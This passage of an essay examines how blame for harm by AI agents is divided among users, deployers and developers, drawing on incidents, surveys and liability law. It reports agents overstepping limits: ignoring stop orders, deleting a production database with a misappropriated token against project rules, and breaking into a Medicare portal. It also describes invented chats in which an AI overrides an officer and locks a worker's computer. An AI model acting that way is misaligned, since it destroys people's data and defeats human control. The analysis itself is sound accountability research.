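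Intelligibberish (2026), a blog, took Yue's side on this point, objecting to a design that requires users to know a magic word. PC Gamer wondered whether the story was real, because it seemed strange that she hadn't tried the word "stop" on its own.

Lemkin and Yue had each given an agent a clear limit that it broke, but Lemkin received an apology and a refund, while Yue was criticized. One possible reason is that Yue studies how agents fail, so in the path model she had more capacity to foresee the failure. Another is that she had no company to complain to, because she had installed a free tool herself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists her both as the person who deployed the agent and as one of those it harmed, and lists its creator, Peter Steinberger, among the developers. Yue also readily blamed herself, which may have encouraged others to blame her. Two cases can't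 show which reason mattered most.

### What the agent could reach

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. He described his loss in April 2026 in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was part of Cursor, a popular programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted PocketOS's database.

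The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using a token (a key that lets software act on an account) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volume deletions. One command deleted the live database in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

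Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers opened on Saturday without records of who was coming to collect a car. Railway later recovered the data.

This case combines version (b) with version (c). The token gave much more access than the job required, and Crane's project rules also prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless somebody asked for them. Crane blamed Cursor for marketing safeguards that didn't work, and Railway for a design that let a single command destroy everything. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. He defended himself by saying that nobody had told him what the token could do, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

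Railway accepted part of the blame. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the company, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions through the older route the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

The two sides disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the set-up process didn't make clear which one to choose. Apart from a separate system for outside apps, none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of action, such as changing domains. A more careful customer could have chosen a narrower token, but perhaps not one that was unable to delete.

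Blame depends a good deal on which of them is right. Railway was responsible for the broad access if it offered only a key with full access, but Crane was partly responsible if he passed over a narrower one. A confusing menu would make his mistake easier to forgive.

Some commentators thought Crane should not blame anyone else. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, accused him of trying to shift responsibility for his own decisions and said he should be ashamed. ServiceNow reports that the most common reaction online was some version of "You are responsible for your system", though it gives no count. Other programmers thought this demanded too much, and one asked whether customers were really supposed to test every function that a key might allow. ServiceNow itself blames the architecture around the model. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a product for controlling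 agents, but Railway's account largely confirms that the system lacked a confirmation step and that the backups were misplaced.

Crane's post spread partly because of what he called the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. Alvim objected that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard can. More usefully, ServiceNow points out that an explanation produced afterwards may have no causal connection to what happened, so investigators need the session log.

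A confession could still shift readers' blame towards the agent, because it makes the agent look like somebody who knew the rules and defied them. Under the path model, people assign heavy blame for deliberate violations without a good reason. Nobody has tested whether confessions have this effect. Crane himself used the confession against the companies, as proof that written safety rules hadn't worked.

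Amazon's case is the clearest example of a company blaming the user, in this case its own employee. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. A tool that customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China.

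Amazon responded publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise, and the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

"User error" could refer to at least two mistakes here. The engineer let the agent make changes without the second person's approval normally required, and somebody gave the engineer's role too much access. Amazon cited the access in its statement but didn't say who set it up, and it may not have been the engineer. Descriptions of the missing approval also differ in whom they blame. Wang and colleagues write that the agent bypassed the two-person rule, while Amazon employees told the Financial Times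 that the engineers hadn't required a second approval.

Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an AI agent made this one. Amazon is right that the access made the error possible, since narrower access would have stopped a human or an agent. But its argument doesn't address how likely either was to delete a working system in order to fix it. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent solve a problem without intervening. Employees also said that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week and tracked whether they did. If that pressure encouraged careless use, Amazon is partly at fault even if its own account of the outages is correct.

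Amazon had a commercial reason to blame an engineer's mistake rather than its AI agent, Kiro, which it sells to other companies. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected its cloud services "entirely false".

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Replit and Railway also added controls after their incidents, but unlike Amazon, they had accepted some fault. In the path model, the new requirement shows capacity, since Amazon could have introduced it earlier. It doesn't prove fault, because companies also guard against errors they didn't cause, and Amazon says it made the changes to learn from the event.

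### No outside user to blame

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the user, the deployer and the developer. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this account and says that the agent took both public and non-public data.

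OpenAI's staff had asked for research, and no outside customer had typed a careless instruction or granted too much access. The agent found a flaw that let it send commands to the server without a password, whereas Kiro and Cursor's agent had relied on broad permissions.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address where members of the public can report security problems. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and how a model had found a way to use it, offered a briefing, and said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. The email resembled one an independent researcher would send after finding a flaw in somebody else's server, although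 here the sender's own agent had broken in.

The government saw the incident as a break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later that month, saying that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). He also complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

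The delay was the easiest part to blame on people. OpenAI's staff knew about the break-in for at least four weeks before they wrote to the agency, and the agent's autonomy doesn't explain that. Observers may disagree about whether OpenAI could have foreseen what an experimental agent would do on one of billions of runs, but any responsibility gap would cover only the night of 19 June.

Australian officials were also slow, though by days rather than weeks. Services Australia's staff first saw OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent it. The portal had also accepted commands from a stranger. Someone inclined to blame the victim could cite these facts, as they could cite Tomasz's missing backup. The government has an interest in focusing on OpenAI's silence, just as Amazon had an interest in the phrase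 "user error".

By November the government was planning an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Under the plan, companies would have to report such breaches (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026) and could face "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In September, officials had also raised possible law enforcement action (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). A duty to report would have directly addressed the conduct that Albanese criticised most, though it wouldn't have kept the agent out of the portal.

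The public can follow these events day by day only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in late November.

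## Surveys and interviews on who should answer for an agent's mistakes

The people who criticised Crane and Yue knew what each had typed and what the agent had destroyed. Survey respondents usually say who should answer for an AI system's mistakes in general, without being told about a specific one. Most recent surveys concern AI at work, where the user is an employee. Companies that sell AI products, or advice about them, ran several of these surveys and have an interest in the answers.

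### The public

One in seven British people feared that a personal AI agent with too much control over their lives might break the law and get them into legal trouble, according to TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’*, published in November 2026. But they weren't willing to accept responsibility if that happened, and many blamed the agent's designer instead.

These two answers are compatible, because people can expect the law to pursue them and think that unfair. The other six in seven didn't necessarily feel safe from blame. Some may have trusted an agent to obey the law, and others may never have considered the possibility. The respondents were also imagining their own agents, which gave them a reason to blame somebody else. Carro and Lagnado's participants had no such reason but also blamed the developer more than a user who hadn't asked for a crime, though they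 had read that the developer had skipped its tests.

It is hard to find a national poll from 2025 or 2026 that asked a representative sample who should answer for harm done by AI. The nearest substitute in the research on blame is a study by Awad and colleagues in which 2,000 Americans judged car crashes.

### Workers

Asana, which sells work-management software, commissioned a survey of 2,025 workers, 1,021 of them in the UK. The survey asked who should be accountable when an AI agent fails. According to Startups Magazine's *UK companies lack accountability on AI errors*, 20 per cent named the end user, 18 per cent IT teams and 9 per cent the agent's creator, while 39 per cent said that no one was responsible or didn't know whom to blame. These figures add up to 86 per cent, which suggests that each worker could choose only one answer and that the rest chose something else. The end user's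 two-point lead over IT teams could be due to chance, even if the sample was perfectly random.

The 39 per cent includes both workers who said no one is responsible and workers who said they didn't know, so we can't tell from it how many believe in something like Matthias's responsibility gap. Those who didn't know may have been unaware of their employer's policy, and many employers had little policy. Only 10 per cent of organisations had a clear ethical framework for agents, and 9 per cent reviewed agents that employees had created.

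"The agent's creator" is also ambiguous. Some workers may have taken it to mean a colleague rather than the developer, since 26 per cent of organisations let employees create agents without a manager's approval. If so, fewer than 9 per cent blamed the company that built the underlying model.

Nearly three-quarters of the workers used agents, and 64 per cent called agents unreliable. Under the path model, relying on a tool known to be unreliable should raise the user's blame, because the user can foresee trouble. Yet only one worker in five held the user responsible. Workers may have been reluctant to blame people like themselves, or they may have thought that an unreliable product is mainly its supplier's fault.

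Asana concludes that organisations should treat agents like teammates and define who is responsible for what. It has a commercial interest in the teammate advice, and an experiment by Wiles and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that advice, because some managers in it checked an "AI employee" less well than an "AI tool".

Workers may have to answer for an AI system's decision even if nobody thinks they caused it. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes an interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions that AI systems had made. The article warns that if a company names one employee as an agent's owner, it may push the blame onto somebody who didn't design the system and had little power to stop it. This is like Elish's crumple zone, except that the company chooses the person in advance.

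### Managers and executives

Managers and their staff may see an agent's mistake differently because managers think better of the training their staff have had. The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective surveyed 1,416 people at large American companies for Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), the fourth in a yearly series and the first to compare leaders' views with those of entry-level and mid-level employees. Among leaders, from managers up to chief executives, 78 per cent believed that employees received adequate AI training, but only 56 per cent of the employees agreed, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

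That gap could lead managers and employees to disagree about blame. A manager who thinks an employee was properly trained will think the employee could have prevented the mistake, while the employee may feel that the company gave them a tool without explaining it. However, the training figures don't show that managers do blame their staff more.

Tech.co, a technology website, surveyed business leaders about a case in which a manager lets an employee use an AI tool such as ChatGPT for an important task, and the tool makes a serious error. It asked them "who is responsible – the AI tool, the employee, or the manager?" and received only 69 responses. *Business Leaders Can’t Agree on Who’s to Blame for AI Mistakes* reports that 31.9 per cent blamed the employee alone and 33.3 per cent blamed the employee and manager together. Many of those who blamed the employee reasoned that AI is one of many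 tools at work, and that whoever uses a tool must use it properly.

About two-thirds of Tech.co's leaders assigned the user at least part of the blame, compared with 20 per cent of Asana's workers. Part of the difference may be because the leaders were judging a subordinate, but the questions also differed. Tech.co's leaders could split the blame between two people, and their options didn't include a company outside the workplace. With 69 answers, each percentage also has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The manager's permission in this question was for using the tool at all, so the answers don't show whom the leaders would blame when a user gives an agent too much access.

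Other surveys of executives concern who is in charge of AI, which is easily mistaken for who is to blame when it fails:

- The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders in several countries, and 37 per cent said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear, reports Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*.
- Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, asked more than 1,800 executives who was primarily accountable for AI initiatives and their delivery. According to ITPro's *Businesses still don’t know who’s accountable for AI at executive level*, 25 per cent named the chief information officer, 16 per cent an AI leader and 12 per cent the head of a business unit. Another 12 per cent were unsure or thought the question didn't apply.
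- IBM, which sells AI systems and software for governing them, found many British businesses split on where responsibility lies, as Moore (2026), in *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*, reports.

The Conference Board's 37 per cent and Asana's 39 per cent measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. An executive can be unsure who should approve an AI project and still be certain that an employee who let an agent delete a database is at fault. Unclear ownership matters more for the deployer's blame, because it reduces the chance that anyone was checking what agents could access.

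### Experts

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consultancy BCG asked their international panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 72 per cent agreed or strongly agreed. One of them, Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, said that calling agents autonomous decision makers enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary".

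The vote rules out leaving the agent to answer for itself but doesn't settle who should answer instead. A panellist could agree because they think only humans can be morally responsible, or because they think today's agents make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. The organisers also chose the panellists, so the 72 per cent figure applies to this panel, not to AI experts in general.

The panel's view contrasts with how ordinary people assign blame when they read a story. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave most of the blame to the AI when it chose to rob a bank, and Kneer and Christen's participants held an autonomous aircraft responsible for a massacre. Unlike these readers, the experts were considering how organisations should be run, and a rule that blames the agent works badly there because it leaves nobody with a reason to prevent the next mistake.

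### Interviews that move from principles to cases

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who weren't AI experts, including some who didn't use chatbots. Banks chose people with varied jobs, education and politics, though few conservatives took part. Participants first answered general questions about large language models, then discussed how such systems could be good or bad, and finally saw seven invented chats in which an AI system misbehaved.

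In the general part, 17 of the 28 participants brought up people using AI badly. One said that such misuse wasn't the AI's problem but "a people problem." Participants criticised the AI itself much more once they had a particular conversation in front of them.

Two of the chats involve an AI system that oversteps. In one, a military officer asks for a weather analysis before an advance, and the AI bypasses him and sends its advice to his superiors. Twenty participants judged this bad behaviour, most often because the AI had acted without consent or gone beyond the request. Five had mixed feelings, mostly because they thought it was trying to keep people safe. In the other, the AI refuses a worker's request for some leisure and blocks all non-work use of the computer for 48 hours. Twenty-one participants called that bad. One compared AI to a bag of company documents, which shouldn't "reach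 its hands out of the bag and start grabbing other things".

The other seven were undecided about the locked computer, and most of them asked, without prompting, whether the worker had requested such strictness or a manager had approved it. This is modest evidence that people consider both facts relevant, though it doesn't show how much either would change the blame they assign.

For each of the seven chats, some participants also blamed the user. Some thought the user should have understood what the system could and couldn't do. Others asked why the user hadn't switched it off or tried a different one, and one remarked, "You can always just walk away." Still others blamed the programmer because, in their view, whatever the technology does comes from whoever made it. Even people who didn't use chatbots made these criticisms. Participants blamed the user and the programmer least when the AI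 advised a student to write a chaotic, illogical paper, advice that many took as a sign the system was broken.

Experienced users often blamed poor prompting. One said that the user "did not give clear parameters on what exactly she was looking for". But when a vague request for help with a holiday in Hawaii produced a hotel inside a volcano and flying dogs, some participants criticised the AI for not following up on the request properly. People can therefore blame the user for an unclear instruction and the system for not asking for clarification. Banks doesn't report how many people took each view.

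The advice to walk away suits chatbots much better than agents. Leaving an insulting chatbot ends the harm, but an agent keeps working after its user leaves. Fowler had walked away from his computer when Operator bought the eggs, and Yue had to run to hers. Banks's participants might have been more forgiving of users who couldn't stop the system, or harsher towards those who left it running. The sample was also small, one researcher interpreted all the answers, and the participants knew the chats were invented.

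### Why general answers and judgments of cases differ

Banks draws on construal level theory, which describes how people think about near and distant things. People judging a distant wrong tend to apply a moral principle, pay less attention to circumstances and judge more severely. When people are asked who is responsible for AI mistakes at work, the principle available to them is that people answer for the tools they use. That principle would probably count against Ruth in both version (a) and version (c), although she had forbidden deletion in (c), because respondents would learn of the ban only from a description of the case.

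*Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a survey of workers that is consistent with this. When AI-written safety documents that nobody had reviewed led to an injury, workers blamed leaders and safety teams, not employees. Workers in Asana's survey, who were not given a specific case, named the end user slightly more often than anyone else. The lack of review probably matters, because it points to people whose job was to review the documents. But the surveys differ in other ways, and the mention of safety documents may have prompted workers to think of safety teams whatever had gone wrong.

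People answering a general question also have to imagine the AI system for themselves. In the Wharton survey, 67 per cent of respondents said that they used agents, but only 17 per cent said that their companies let agents act autonomously. Many workers and managers may therefore picture a tool that drafts text for somebody to check, which makes the user seem almost automatically responsible. The user's responsibility is less obvious when an agent deletes files overnight.

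The choice of parties limits the answers further. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, notes that people in various studies blamed the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. Few surveys offer the same parties as the experiments do:

| Study | User | AI system | Companies behind it | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startups Magazine, on Asana's workers | Yes | Not among the reported answers | "The agent's creator", which is ambiguous | IT teams |
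| Tech.co | Yes, as the employee | Yes | No | The manager |
| Carro and Lagnado | Yes | Yes | The developer, in one study | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | In the first round only | The deployer | The victim |

If someone thinks the company that sold Ruth's assistant is mainly at fault, Nguyen and colleagues would record that as blame for the deployer. The closest of Tech.co's three options is "the AI tool", so the same opinion would look like blame for a machine. In Asana's survey, it might appear as blame for the agent's creator.

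The percentages don't measure the same thing either. Asana's 20 per cent is a proportion of workers, while the 41 per cent that mock jurors gave Mr V is an average share of fault. If every worker thought that the user deserved 40 per cent of the blame and the company 60, a survey that accepted only one answer would show nobody blaming the user.

The surveys also mostly don't define "responsible". Workers who name the IT team may mean that it should repair the damage, while managers who name the employee may mean that checking the work is part of the employee's job. The two groups can therefore name different parties and still agree about who did wrong.

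## Accountability rules compared with what people judge fair

Courts have to decide who pays even when the public disagrees about who did wrong. For harm by AI agents, they mostly adapt existing rules for employees, products and careless people, though a few legislatures have added new ones. Some of these rules match people's judgments in experiments more closely than others. A rule that matches poorly may still be right, because it also has to give companies and users a reason to be careful, which participants judging a short scenario don't need to consider.

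### Agency law and the incomplete instruction

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to analyze AI agents. In agency law, the "principal" is the person for whom an agent acts. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which website to use, which customers to pursue and how to market to them. A more detailed instruction would help, but no principal can foresee every choice. Many leave gaps on purpose because the agent will be better placed to decide later.

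Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law, an agent must fill those gaps by inferring "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants, and in some circumstances must ask. But Kolt notes that an agent that checks every detail saves its principal little work.

Agency law also covers harm to third parties such as Tomasz. A principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act fell within the agent's actual authority, or if the principal ratified (accepted) it afterwards. Actual authority includes acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's aims, so principals can be liable for things they never ordered. Ruth might be liable for the deletions in version (a) if her assistant were a person, since throwing things out is a normal part of tidying. Her ban in version (c) puts deletion outside the assistant's authority, so Tomasz could hold her liable only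 if the harm was foreseeable and she had been careless in choosing, supervising or otherwise controlling the assistant.

The psychological theories also mostly favour Ruth in version (c), but law and intuition differ in Carro and Lagnado's bank story. Robbing a bank isn't incidental to making money quickly, so Brown would probably not be liable as a principal for setting that open-ended goal. Readers still gave him a blame score of about 50 out of 100.

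Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problem and doesn't argue that it already applies. Under the same Restatement, computer programs can't be agents and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Taken literally, that makes the assistant a tool and each deletion close to Ruth's own act, which is harsher on users than participants were in most of the experiments. The Restatement limits the claim to "at present", and some scholars would apply agency law more readily as systems become more autonomous.

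Drawing on the philosopher Matthew Oliver, Kolt warns that under that approach a company could reduce its liability by failing to control its AI, because a principal's liability depends partly on control. Kolt's alternative is to divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to repair it. A deployer is usually better able than a user to do both, because it has the test results, can change the design and has more money. The people Lima and colleagues surveyed about payment would probably agree, since they expected developers to pay more than users.

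California has blocked the crudest form of the escape from responsibility that worried Oliver. Under a law in force since 1 January 2026, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), called the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". But defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, so a deployer can still blame user error, as Amazon did publicly.

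### The deployer as employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer was not at fault. If courts treated an AI agent as the deployer's employee, the deployer would take on the agent's whole share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues give a practical reason for treating agents this way. If a company is liable for a human worker's mistakes but not for those of an AI system in the same job, it can cut its liability by replacing staff with software.

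In most of the judgments that blamed the AI, though, mock jurors shifted some of that blame to the user or the victim. One juror who did follow the employer's logic wrote that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

The jurors' reluctance makes some sense, because the user gives the agent its work. The comparison with an employee fits best when a company runs an agent itself, for instance to answer customers' complaints. It also fits version (c), where Ruth gave the right order and the deployer's product didn't follow it. It fits version (d) badly, because making the deployer pay for everything would ignore that Ruth approved the deletions.

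Courts have begun to hear cases where the roles are mixed. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), an article from a payments news site, describes a discrimination lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Under that theory, the vendor can be directly liable alongside its customers, which is closer to how people divide blame than a rule that holds only one employer liable.

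### A defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, that go on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The manufacturer can be the firm that built the product or one that sells it under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which for an AI agent could include the developer of the model.

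Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the company holds the session logs. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect if a company refuses. A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which leaves a small part of the responsibility gap in place.

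A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", given how the company presents it and how people can be expected to use it. This test makes public expectations part of the law. A deployer that advertises an agent as asking before it buys anything raises what people are entitled to expect. Foreseeable use surely includes vague requests, since almost everyone makes them, so Ruth's loose wording in version (a) could count against the product instead of excusing it. Judges still decide which expectations people are "entitled" to have, and they needn't accept that an assistant should always guess correctly.

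Mock jurors gave everyone a share of the blame, but under the directive, a third party's conduct doesn't reduce what the company owes the injured person. The company may be able to recover some of the money from that third party under national law. If Ruth was careless, the company would still owe Tomasz the full amount. Tomasz's own fault could reduce that amount, and if the files were Ruth's, her carelessness could reduce what the company owes her.

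However, Tomasz couldn't use the directive. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for data used professionally, and his plans were for work. It also seems to exclude an unwanted purchase like the eggs, which costs money without damaging anything. It doesn't cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which may rule out OpenClaw. Probably none of the six incidents from 2025 and 2026 would have qualified, even if they had all happened in Europe after the start date. The victims would need to rely on contract law or negligence, which the directive leaves in place. American victims have fewer options, since Nguyen and colleagues report that no US jurisdiction has passed a strict liability rule for AI products.

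### The careless user

Negligence law is the closest to how people ordinarily assign blame, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen and done. One mock juror in the leaked-manuscript case mainly blamed the editor "for improperly prompting the AI system". The juror assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the deployer, reasoning that many users don't understand how to prompt and the company should have put safeguards in place.

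It is hard to decide what a reasonably careful user would do. Jurors who have never supervised an agent will probably imagine someone more alert than the people in the studies of users at work, who often approved or missed things they had a chance to catch. A fairer standard would be based on how well users do with the prompts and settings they actually get. It would treat a deliberate choice, such as switching off approvals for deletions when a narrower option was available, as more careless than a mistaken click. For companies, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns, in an analysis summarised by PYMNTS, that what counts as reasonable care now may look negligent once the industry settles on common safeguards.

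A user's permission also has legal limits that the blame experiments don't test. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to people's Amazon accounts. The users had told it to log in, but Amazon hadn't authorised it, and the court held that the users' permission wasn't enough. The case had reached an appeals court by June. Ruth's position is similar in that she could open Tomasz's files and let the assistant reach them, but didn't necessarily have the right to let it destroy them.

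### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026, requires courts in discrimination lawsuits to decide how much fault lies with the developer of an automated system and how much with the deployer. The law replaces the state's earlier AI Act and covers systems that influence important decisions about people, such as those on hiring, lending, housing and health care. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

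Under the law, a "deployer" is a business that applies the system to people, such as an employer screening applicants, and a "developer" is a company that builds or sells it. In Ruth's case, the theatre would be closest to a Colorado deployer, and the company that sold the assistant would be a developer. The rule therefore divides fault between a business user and its supplier. This matches the findings of Lima and colleagues, whose participants blamed both heavily in the hiring and hospital cases.

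The details of Colorado's law favour whichever side stayed within its role. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. A business that uses the system for something else carries the risk itself. Neither side can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other, except that a developer keeps this protection if it met its disclosure duties and the business used the system in a way the developer hadn't intended. Nguyen and colleagues expect companies to settle such matters by contract, but Colorado has mostly ruled that out for these lawsuits.

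The law doesn't apply to Ruth, because it excludes routine workflow management. But its definition of "meaningful human review" is a useful test of her click in version (d). The reviewer must have the authority to override the system, be trained for the task, look at the underlying evidence and not just default to the system's output. Ruth had the authority, but she never opened the list. Colorado uses this definition when someone asks a business to reconsider a decision, not to settle who is at fault. A similar test could help courts decide when an approval should count heavily against the person who gave it.

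### Making either defendant pay the whole award

When fault is divided by percentage, victims aren't fully compensated if one party can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could collect the whole award from either one, minus a deduction for the victim's own fault. The proposal covers unintentional harm that courts can't separate into parts. A company that took reasonable care would owe nothing.

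Take a $100,000 loss and the shares that three mock jurors first gave in the manuscript case, with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. Suppose the company can pay in full but the user has only $10,000. What the victim collects depends on where the AI's 15 per cent goes:

| AI's share goes to | Victim / company / user | Each pays only its own share | Joint and several liability |
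|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $65,000 | $90,000 |
| The user | 10 / 40 / 50 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| The victim | 25 / 40 / 35 | $50,000 | $75,000 |

When the AI's share of the blame shifts to the user, the victim loses $15,000 under the ordinary rule and nothing under the proposal. When it shifts to the victim, the proposal doesn't help, because the victim's own share comes off the award first. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies to about a quarter of the judgments that blamed the AI. Jurors can't easily correct for a user who can't pay either, since American courts generally keep evidence of the parties' wealth from them.

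The obvious objection is that the proposal would burden small firms. In an example from the experiment's payment calculator, the victim has 19 per cent of the fault, the user 80 and the company 1. The company would owe $1,000 if each defendant paid only its own share, but up to $81,000 under the proposal. A large company can insure against that, while a start-up might close or never launch. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the rule could slow smaller developers but think that stronger reasons to prevent and insure against harm outweigh this. They do not estimate the size of either effect. The European directive, which also allows joint and several liability, gives small software firms some relief. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover the money from that firm, but the injured person can still sue the small firm.

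Users can also end up paying part of the company's share. In the table's second row, if the company had only $10,000 and the user had savings, the user would owe $80,000 instead of $50,000. Nguyen and colleagues designed the rule partly because users usually have less money than companies, but Ruth might well have more than a failed start-up. A version that made only companies liable for the whole award would avoid this problem.

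Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some pollution cases, so the proposal isn't legally unusual. The experiment doesn't show whether people would think it fair, because participants weren't asked whether a company with 1 per cent of the fault should pay everybody's share.

### How much weight public intuition should carry

One reason to let public intuition guide the rules is that people may stop trusting courts whose verdicts seem unjust to them. Danaher predicted something similar for cases where machines cause harm and victims find nobody to punish. The prediction is plausible, but the experiments on AI agents only measured participants' judgments, not how they would react to a court that disagreed with them.

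Jurors also rely on their intuitions, whatever the rule. One mock juror had assigned 20 per cent of the fault to the author whose manuscript was leaked, then learned that a victim with any fault would get nothing. The juror cut the share to zero, explaining that the author couldn't have foreseen what the editor would do. Such changes were rare, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that jurors override rules they dislike. But jurors have plenty of freedom when they first set the shares, because nobody can prove that 40 per cent should have been 30.

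Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that AI systems can't be responsible, because responsibility requires moral understanding, but that publicly blaming them can show investigators where to look. Their main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. The families who sued allege that the company used it to deny care to elderly patients while knowing that 90 per cent of its denials were wrong. UnitedHealth says that people made the coverage decisions and the tool was only a guide. Killoran and Park think that dismissing anger at the algorithm as irrational would throw away evidence about how the insurer used it.

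They sort blame into three kinds. In "ignorance", people don't understand how the system reached its result, which suggests the system wasn't transparent enough. In "diminished control", people couldn't overrule or stop it, which suggests the design left them too little authority. In "condemnation", people think the system crossed a moral line. Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw fit the second kind, and Jason Lemkin's complaint that Replit's agent "ignores all orders" fits the second or the third.

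This is a sensible way to begin an investigation, but Killoran and Park propose it in an opinion article and don't test whether the kind of blame points to the right cause. People can be ignorant of a system even when its maker has explained it well. The scheme deals with blame aimed at the AI, but much of the public criticism after Yue's and Crane's losses fell on the users. Somebody who faults a user for not stopping an agent may not know that the stop command failed, and investigators can learn something about the product from that ignorance too.

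The main argument against following intuition more closely is that it changes easily. The blame people assigned to Brown for his vague request depended on how Carro and Lagnado described everyone else. In a trial, the lawyers for each side choose the description, and a deployer can usually afford better lawyers than a user can. People can also blame those who had little control, such as Elish's operators. A rule that copied these intuitions would hold users responsible for failures they had no realistic way to catch.

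Public intuition therefore seems a better guide to which facts should matter than to how much each party should pay. People care whether someone meant the harm, could have foreseen it or tried to prevent it, and negligence law already depends on the last two. Intuition also deserves considerable weight where the law depends on what people expect. If most users believe that an agent will obey a typed ban, and a deployer knows that it sometimes won't, a survey showing that belief would be good evidence in a case like version (c). It would help show both that Ruth took a reasonable precaution and that the product was less safe than she was entitled to expect.
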